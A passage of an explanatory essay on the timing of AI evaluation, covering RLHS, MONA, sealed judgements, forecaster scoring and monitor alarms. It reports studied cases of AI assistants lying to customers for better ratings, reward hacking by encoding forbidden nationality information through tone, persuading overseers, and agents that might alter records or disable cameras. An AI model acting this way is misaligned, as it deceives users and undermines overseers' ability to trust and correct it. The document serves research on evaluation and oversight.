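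Suppose none of the three televisions has 8K resolution, but the assistant falsely says that one does, and the customer is 90% sure this is true. If the customer expects to pay the lowest price for a suitable television, the purchase seems to be worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1), or 0.8. After an honest answer, the customer would buy nothing, which is worth 0. An immediate rating would therefore favour the lie. After delivery, the purchase turns out to be worth −1, so the honest answer is clearly better.

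RLHS stands for Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation. After a conversation, a simulated customer decides what to buy, and a world model generates the result, such as whether a television meets the customer's requirement. The evaluator rates the conversation only after seeing what happened. In the main experiments, one language model, Llama-3.1-70B, acted as both the evaluator and the world model. Liang and colleagues collected 10,000 training comparisons in each setting and trained two smaller Llama models as assistants.

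With immediate ratings, the customers' satisfaction rose during training while their true utility fell, eventually below zero, meaning that on average they would have been better off buying nothing. With simulated results, satisfaction and utility both rose, and utility ended above zero. The pattern was similar when the assistants recommended restaurants and university courses. Liang and colleagues also report that RLHS improved utility and satisfaction in a study with human participants.

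Training only on the shop also changed how truthfully the models answered other questions. On TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite false answers, the model trained on simulated results did better than before, and the one trained on immediate ratings did worse. This makes it less likely that RLHS only taught the model the rules of the shop.

The shop is close to an ideal case for judging afterwards, because the simulation can look up whether a television has 8K resolution and the utility measure captures what the customer wants. For advice about a career or a company merger, the world model would have to predict consequences that nobody can look up. Liang and colleagues argue that the world model's errors would at least be independent of what the assistant said, so the assistant would have no incentive to cause them. But independent errors can still reward bad advice if the world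 model is wrong in a consistent direction.

### Where the two arguments part

Both methods address a system's ability to influence its own evaluation. Liang and colleagues' method addresses influence on what the evaluator expects, while MONA, the method from Farquhar and colleagues, addresses influence on what the evaluator later observes. MONA does not solve the first problem. Farquhar and colleagues prove that their agent has no incentive to control later states or rewards, but acknowledge that it still has an incentive to persuade the overseer that an action will turn out well. The false claim about the television requires only one step, so MONA would not prevent it.

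In another version of the loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues replaced the overseer's approval with the result of a simulated continuation. A second model, which did not change during training, read the first model's summary and made the loan decision. The quality of that decision determined the reward for the summary. The first model again learned to convey nationality through tone, and the second model responded to it. Judging afterwards brought back the reward hacking, even though the first model was still trained on one step at a time.

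This is close to what RLHS does, since both methods simulate how a reader would act on the text and reward the result. The outcomes differ because the two experiments count different things as a good result. In the shop, a good answer is one that leads to a suitable purchase. In the loan data, using information that the designers had forbidden produced the best results. Judging afterwards therefore works well when the outcome measure includes everything that matters and the system can't tamper with it. If the measure omits something important, evaluators who see more of the outcome will reward the wrong behaviour more reliably.

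Farquhar and colleagues discuss RLHS and argue that, for future systems with superhuman abilities, judging plans beforehand and using other methods against single-step persuasion will be safer. They expect persuasion in a single step to be easier to detect. They call this a pragmatic argument, and neither paper tests it. A convincing false claim may also be hard to detect, especially if the overseer knows less about the subject than the system does.

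For a shopping assistant, the evidence favours judging after the outcome, because the main danger is a misleading claim and the result is easy to check. For an agent that can alter records or disable a camera, the observed result is less trustworthy, so the case for judging beforehand is stronger. If a mistake would be irreversible, someone has to judge the plan in advance, whichever method developers used in training.

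### Learning from a result without taking credit for it

A judge that rates plans in advance still needs to learn from results. Suppose it gives a plan an 80% chance of success and the plan fails, for a squared error of 0.64. The judge may discover that it overlooked a missing software package and check for one next time. Such *feedback for learning* should use everything known about the failure.

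Credit for foresight must depend only on the judgement made beforehand. If the judge lowered its estimate of success to 30% after the plan failed, the squared error would be only 0.09, but the improvement would come from knowing the result. An outcome can be used to score an earlier judgement and to improve later ones, as long as it does not change the judgement being scored. The simplest safeguard is to seal the judgement before the plan begins.

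*Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (2026) tests an AI judge that decides from the record of a run whether an agent succeeded. Such judges tend to believe an agent's own account of its success, so they pass runs that failed. The researchers repeatedly revised the judge's instructions by comparing its decisions with the true outcomes of a small set of runs. They then froze the instructions and tested the judge on different tasks without giving it the outcomes. The judge still assessed finished runs, so the test measures detection rather than foresight, but using known outcomes to revise the instructions and withholding them during testing would also work for a judge of plans.

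Evaluators can also limit what the judge sees at each step. In *Counsel* (2026), AI judges review an agent's actions one at a time. The judge sees each action and the information the agent had when it acted, but nothing from later steps, so it can't criticise the agent for ignoring an error message that had not yet appeared.

*Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (2026) adds a way to catch a system that relies on later evidence. In its tests of medical AI, each piece of evidence has a random four-character code. If a system cites the code of a test result that was not yet available at the time of the decision, it must have used the later record. This method finds only explicit citations, so it gives a minimum estimate of how often hindsight affects decisions. The check for these citations is separate from the rating of the medical decision, so knowledge of the later evidence can't influence that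 rating.

The separation is harder to maintain in training. If developers keep adjusting a judge to match an agent's results, and also train that agent on the judge's ratings, the results will again influence the agent's rewards. For this reason, Farquhar and colleagues warn against building step-by-step rewards from outcomes. Adjusting the judge on earlier outcomes is much less risky in an evaluation, because the agent does not learn from the judge.

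### Judging research proposals

Research plans are especially hard to judge, because the results may take months and depend partly on luck. In *TASTE* (2026), Baig, Joren and Benton had AI models choose the better proposal in each of 92 pairs on AI safety. The best model agreed with experts' choices 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans. With only 92 pairs, the model's margin of error is about 10 points either way, so it may have done little better than chance. When Sarah Wang repeated the test in November 2026 with three newer models, two scored near chance and one scored below it.

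TASTE uses expert opinions as its correct answers, not the results of the proposed research. Scoring therefore doesn't have to wait for the experiments, and outcome bias can't affect the experts' choices if they don't know any results. But even agreement on every pair would show only that a model shares the experts' judgement. The experts could be wrong about which proposal would work, and the estimated human score of 77% suggests that they often disagree with one another.

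Agreement with experts may still be the right test for a model that will act as MONA's overseer, because its job is to approve steps that knowledgeable people would consider promising. To credit the model with foresight, researchers would have to carry out both proposals in each pair and compare the results with the model's earlier choices. They would also need many pairs, because the better proposal can still have the worse result.

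## Designing the timing of an evaluation

Sealing a judgement before the outcome exists keeps hindsight out of it. The evaluator still has to choose when to read the judgement, which cases to count and what to compare the score with. Making these choices after seeing results can favour one system, even by accident. The following procedure settles them in advance:

1. Name the decision that the output should inform, and the last moment at which it could still change that decision.
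2. Fix the reading times, including one no later than that moment.
3. Record each output and lock it with a timestamp that outsiders can check.
4. Fix the set of cases before anyone knows the outcomes.
5. Keep the cases that never resolve and those in which no alarm goes off.
6. Report the score at every reading time, as a curve against lead time.
7. Compare each score with that of a simple baseline that had the same information at the same moment.

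### A forecaster

Suppose an importer wants to know whether governments will pass new tariffs. Its suppliers need thirty days' notice to change an order, so a later forecast is useless, however accurate. The evaluator picks votes with scheduled dates and scores each forecast as it stood ninety days, thirty days and one day before the vote. The importer should choose a forecaster by the thirty-day score, and the other two scores show how the forecasts change as the vote approaches. For events without a scheduled date, the evaluator counts forward from the day each question opened.

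Forecasters can prove when they made a forecast by publishing it, but rivals can then copy it. *Foresight Arena* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) prevents copying in two steps. Before the deadline, each AI agent publishes a *hash*, a short code computed from its forecasts and a secret random number. Nobody can work out the forecasts from the hash, and changing any forecast would produce a different hash. After the deadline, the agent reveals the forecasts and the secret number, and software on a public blockchain checks that they produce the published hash.

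The timestamp proves when the agent committed to a forecast, not what it knew by then, so the deadline still has to come before information about the outcome starts to leak. Agents could also withhold forecasts that had begun to look wrong, so the evaluator needs a rule for forecasts that are never revealed. Giving each of these the worst possible score would remove the incentive to withhold them.

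Dropping unresolved cases can rank a worse forecaster above a better one. *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring* (Taggart, Loveday and Louis, 2026) simulates 10,000 products that fail after six months on average. One forecaster makes the best possible use of what it knows about each product. A second has the same information but expects failures too soon. After four months, about 21% of the products have failed, and on those alone the second forecaster has the lower error, 0.237 against 0.315.

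Their solution keeps every product. It computes the Brier score, at each moment up to a fixed limit, of the forecast that the product will have failed by then, and adds up the scores. A product still working at the limit counts as not failed at every one of those moments. With a limit of six months, the better forecaster scores 0.232 and the other 0.275, where lower is better. The importer can do something similar by asking whether each tariff will pass *by a given date*, so that a postponed vote counts as a no.

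*Foresight Arena* uses the market price at the deadline as its baseline and subtracts the agent's Brier score from the market's, so an agent that copies the price has an advantage of zero. If the market price implies a 60% chance, the agent predicts 80% and the event happens, the agent's advantage is 0.16 − 0.04, or 0.12.

A baseline can also show where a good score came from. *Leakage-Aware Benchmarking of LLM Forecasting* (2026) tested a language model that ranked investment strategies each month. The median correlation between its rankings and the results was 0.154. A simple method that used the same data to find similar months in the past reached 0.161, although the language model seems to have done better on average. When a real-time estimate of inflation was removed from the language model's inputs, its median correlation fell to 0.009.

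### When two forecasters change places

Suppose two systems forecast a set of events, all of which happen. System A assigns each event a probability of 70% thirty days ahead and 80% one day ahead, while System B assigns 55% and then 95%.

| Reading | Brier score of A | Brier score of B |
|---|---|---|
| Thirty days ahead | 0.09 | 0.2025 |
| One day ahead | 0.04 | 0.0025 |
| Average of the two | 0.065 | 0.1025 |

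A scores better at thirty days and on average, while B scores better on the last reading. On these figures, the importer should choose A, but a newspaper deciding the night before which front page to prepare would choose B.

But these events can't show whether either system has skill, because they all happened and a forecaster who always says 100% would get a perfect score. Suppose each system repeats its forecasts for ten events, of which only seven happen. A then scores 0.21 at thirty days and 0.22 at one day, while B does worse at both times, scoring 0.2325 and 0.2725. If B had instead said 5% the day before each of the three events that did not happen, its one-day score would still be 0.0025. An evaluation needs some events that happen and some that don't to distinguish a well-informed 95% from an exaggerated one.

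Judging forecasters only after disasters, as people often do, has the same flaw. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015), in *Forecaster's Dilemma*, simulated a forecaster who always predicts values far too high. Its mean squared error over all cases was 6.96, against 0.67 for the ideal forecaster, but on the highest 5% of outcomes it appeared better, with 1.61 against 2.12. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) recommends grouping cases by what the forecaster predicted instead of by what happened, as a calibration check does.

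The ranking of forecasters can depend on how far ahead they forecast. In *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025), several language models beat the market price when they forecast far in advance, but the market did better close to resolution because traders reacted to news faster. Yang and colleagues therefore compare each forecast with the price at the same moment and exclude the last three hours before an event resolves. That margin may be too short, because they count back from when the last of an event's markets resolves, and others may have resolved earlier.

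*Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (2026) compared models that estimate economic figures before their release. When the evaluators scored the median of each model's estimates from the day before release instead of its final estimate, GPT-5 and Qwen3-235B swapped the top two places, though the gap between them was small enough to be due to chance. Claude Sonnet 4.5's score changed much more, dropping from −0.029 to −0.132 (higher is better), below a simple statistical baseline.

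A curve of scores at all the preset times shows reversals in model rankings that a single summary number can hide. *Rolling-Origin Validation Reverses Model Rankings in Multi-Step PM10 Forecasting* (2026), a study of air-pollution forecasts, found that models with the same maximum useful lead time could have substantially different scores at shorter lead times. Its baseline was persistence, which assumes that the latest measurement will not change.

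### A plan

Suppose an agent proposes to move a customer database to a new server and then delete the old copy. The operator must decide whether to let it start, so the main estimate to score is the judge's probability of success before the first step. A second estimate, made just before the deletion, could help the operator decide whether to stop the agent. Both times are fair because the operator can recognise each one when it arrives. The evaluator locks the probability together with the exact text of the plan, because an agent that revises its plan halfway is no longer following the plan the judge assessed.

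A complete set of cases is harder to keep for a judge of plans than for a forecaster, because a rejected plan has no outcome. Suppose a judge approves 60 of 100 plans and 48 of those succeed. If 32 of the 40 rejected plans would also have succeeded, both groups have the same 80% success rate, and the judge can't tell good plans from bad ones. The evaluator can check this by running a random sample of the rejected plans on a copy of the system, where a failure does no harm. The evaluator keeps runs that reach a step limit in the results, following a rule set beforehand.

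A suitable baseline is the agent's past success rate on similar tasks, counting only runs that had finished when the judge gave its probability. To check whether the judge recognises good plans or just easy tasks, the evaluator can collect several plans for the same task and run each more than once. Asking the judge again at, say, steps 5 and 10 would show how quickly its predictions improve as results come in.

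### A monitor

The deadline for a monitor's warning depends on how long a response takes. If an agent deletes a database at step 40 and the operator needs five steps' warning to stop it, the deadline is step 35. An alarm at step 37 is correct but too late, so it counts as a miss. Raising no alarm also counts as a miss, so the evaluator has to keep runs without an alarm in the evaluation.

*Early Prediction of Sepsis From Clinical Data* (Reyna, Josef and colleagues, 2020) describes a competition that scored hospital alarms by their timing. An alarm earned credit from 12 hours before the onset of sepsis to 3 hours after it, with the most credit at 6 hours before. Earlier alarms and alarms for patients without sepsis incurred small penalties, and missed cases incurred penalties that grew over time. A system that never raised an alarm scored 0, and the best possible score was 1. The credit after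 onset partly rewards detecting sepsis that has already begun, so a hospital that needs advance warning would have to end the credit sooner.

The competition also showed that AUROC can be a poor guide to an alarm's usefulness. At the two hospitals that had supplied training data, the rank correlations between the entries' AUROCs and their competition scores were 0.79 and 0.84. At a third hospital, the correlation was only 0.05.

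The false-alarm rate should cover the whole run, because stopping a healthy run at any step loses it. A monitor with an independent 1% chance of a false alarm at each step will interrupt about 39% of healthy fifty-step runs. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025) sets the threshold by taking the highest risk score from each of a sample of successful runs and choosing a level that few of those scores exceed. The sample must include at least 29 runs to give 95% confidence that the monitor will interrupt no more than 10% of successful runs. This guarantee applies only if future runs resemble those in the sample.

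Even a low false-alarm rate can create a lot of work when failures are rare. Suppose 20 of 1,000 runs are heading for serious harm, and a monitor catches 16 of them while flagging 5% of the others. The monitor raises 49 false alarms, about three for every true one. A sepsis model described in *Predicting sepsis onset using a machine learned causal probabilistic network algorithm* had an AUROC of 0.950 but still raised 2.5 to 9.9 false alarms for each true one, depending on the threshold.

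The evaluator also has to decide how to count repeated alarms. *Machine learning for early prediction of circulatory failure* (2019) silences further alarms for 30 minutes and counts an alarm as correct if the patient's circulation fails within the next 8 hours. It reports the share of alarms that are correct and the share of failures that had an alarm. Neither number measures how early the warnings came. To measure that, the same researchers proposed reporting the time from the first alarm to the event, according to *Dynamic Survival Analysis for Early Event Prediction* (2024).

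People can judge whether a warning was justified when it came if they see only what was known then. In *A Proactive Longitudinal Clinical Agent for ICU Monitoring*, physicians compared two possible warning times for each case, the system's alert and the actual start of treatment, without knowing which was which. For each time, they saw only the records up to that point. The alerts came a median of 4.84 hours before treatment.

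### Trading accuracy for earliness

Researchers in *early classification of time series* study systems that receive measurements one at a time and must decide when they have seen enough to classify the whole series. *TEASER* (2019) lists three ways to compare such systems. An evaluator can fix the time and compare accuracy, fix the accuracy and compare how early each system reaches it, or combine the two in a harmonic mean:

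HM = 2 × accuracy × (1 − earliness) / (accuracy + 1 − earliness).

Earliness here is the share of the series that the system has seen when it decides, so lower is earlier.

The harmonic mean of accuracy and the fraction of the series not yet seen is convenient, but it can reward guessing. With two equally common classes, a system that is 90% accurate after seeing 80% of the series scores 0.33, while a coin flip at the start scores 0.67.

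Renault, Bondu and colleagues (2024), in *Early Classification of Time Series*, prefer to add the cost of errors to the cost of delay. Suppose a careful system waits for 80% of each series and is wrong 10% of the time, while a coin flip decides immediately and is wrong half the time. If an error costs 1 and waiting for the whole series costs 0.2, the careful system costs 0.1 + 0.16, or 0.26 on average, and the coin flip costs 0.5. If waiting for the whole series costs 1, the careful system costs 0.9 and the coin flip is better. The evaluator therefore has to state the cost of delay. With a hard deadline, that cost stays low until the deadline and then jumps. Renault and colleagues also recommend comparing every system with two naive ones, one that always decides immediately and one that always waits until the end.

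Wu, Der and Keogh (2021), in *When is Early Classification of Time Series Meaningful?*, doubt that most early classification systems would work outside a benchmark. A system trained to recognise the spoken word "cat" from its first sounds will also respond to "catalogue" and "cattle". When Wu and colleagues hid recordings of two hand gestures in long stretches of random data, one leading method raised thousands of false alarms for every correct one. A reply, *Early Classification of Time Series is Meaningful* (2021), defends the field, but the warning also applies to agent monitors. An evaluator should test monitors on long periods of ordinary work as well as on a balanced set of failures and successes.

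Wu and colleagues also found a leak in the benchmarks. Many datasets rescale each recording by its own average and spread, which nobody can calculate until the recording ends. When the researchers shifted the recordings slightly, the accuracy of six methods fell from 87–95% to 59–71%.

One proposal is to judge an alarm by whether it pays for itself. In the example given, an industrial accident costs $1,000 to clean up and acting on an alarm costs $200. The proposal allows five false alarms for each true one, but acting on the true alarm also costs $200, so the break-even point is four.

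### What early and fixed readings cost

Evaluating earlier forecasts means waiting longer for results and using more questions, because the outcomes are usually less certain when the forecasts are made. Suppose one forecaster reports the true probability, q, and another is off by d. The expected difference between their Brier scores is d², and its variance on a single question is 4d²q(1 − q). The number of questions needed to detect the difference is therefore proportional to q(1 − q)/d². Detecting a ten-percentage-point error takes about five times as many questions when the true probability is 50% as when it is 95%.

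Even substantial differences in forecasting skill take many questions to detect. *AI Forecasting Evaluation* cites a simulation in which a perfect forecaster beat one who was off by 12.5 points on average in about 92% of hundred-question tournaments. It estimates that a reliable comparison needs about 200 questions. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov calculate that an agent with a true advantage of 0.02 over the market needs about 350 resolved forecasts to have an 80% chance of showing it. An advantage of 0.01 would take about 1,400.

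A single fixed reading also misses how well a forecaster responds to news. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) found a correlation of 0.57 between the average size of people's updates and their accuracy over a season, after adjusting for participation. Several fixed readings can capture some of this skill, but each gives the evaluator another chance to pick a flattering result. Naming the main reading in advance limits that risk.

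In *From Forecast Scores to Auditable Benchmarks*, Wen and Gui tested their forecasting method on 24 past events, and it improved the Brier score from 0.282 to 0.214. Because they had explored several comparisons and the improvement was not statistically significant (p = 0.064), they treat it as descriptive and propose registering future tests in advance.

### When to read late

It is appropriate to measure an AI's prediction or confidence late in a run when the decision that depends on it also comes late. An operator choosing whether to accept an agent's finished answer or have it try again should use the agent's confidence at the end of the run. A security team that can disconnect a server within a minute may only need to detect a break-in, in which case the useful measure is the number of seconds between the first sign of the break-in and the alarm.

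The baseline has to use the information available when the AI's output is scored. If an error message is already in the record at that point, the evaluator should compare the monitor with a simple rule that searches for error messages. Similarly, the evaluator should compare a forecast recorded on election night with the market price from the same minute.
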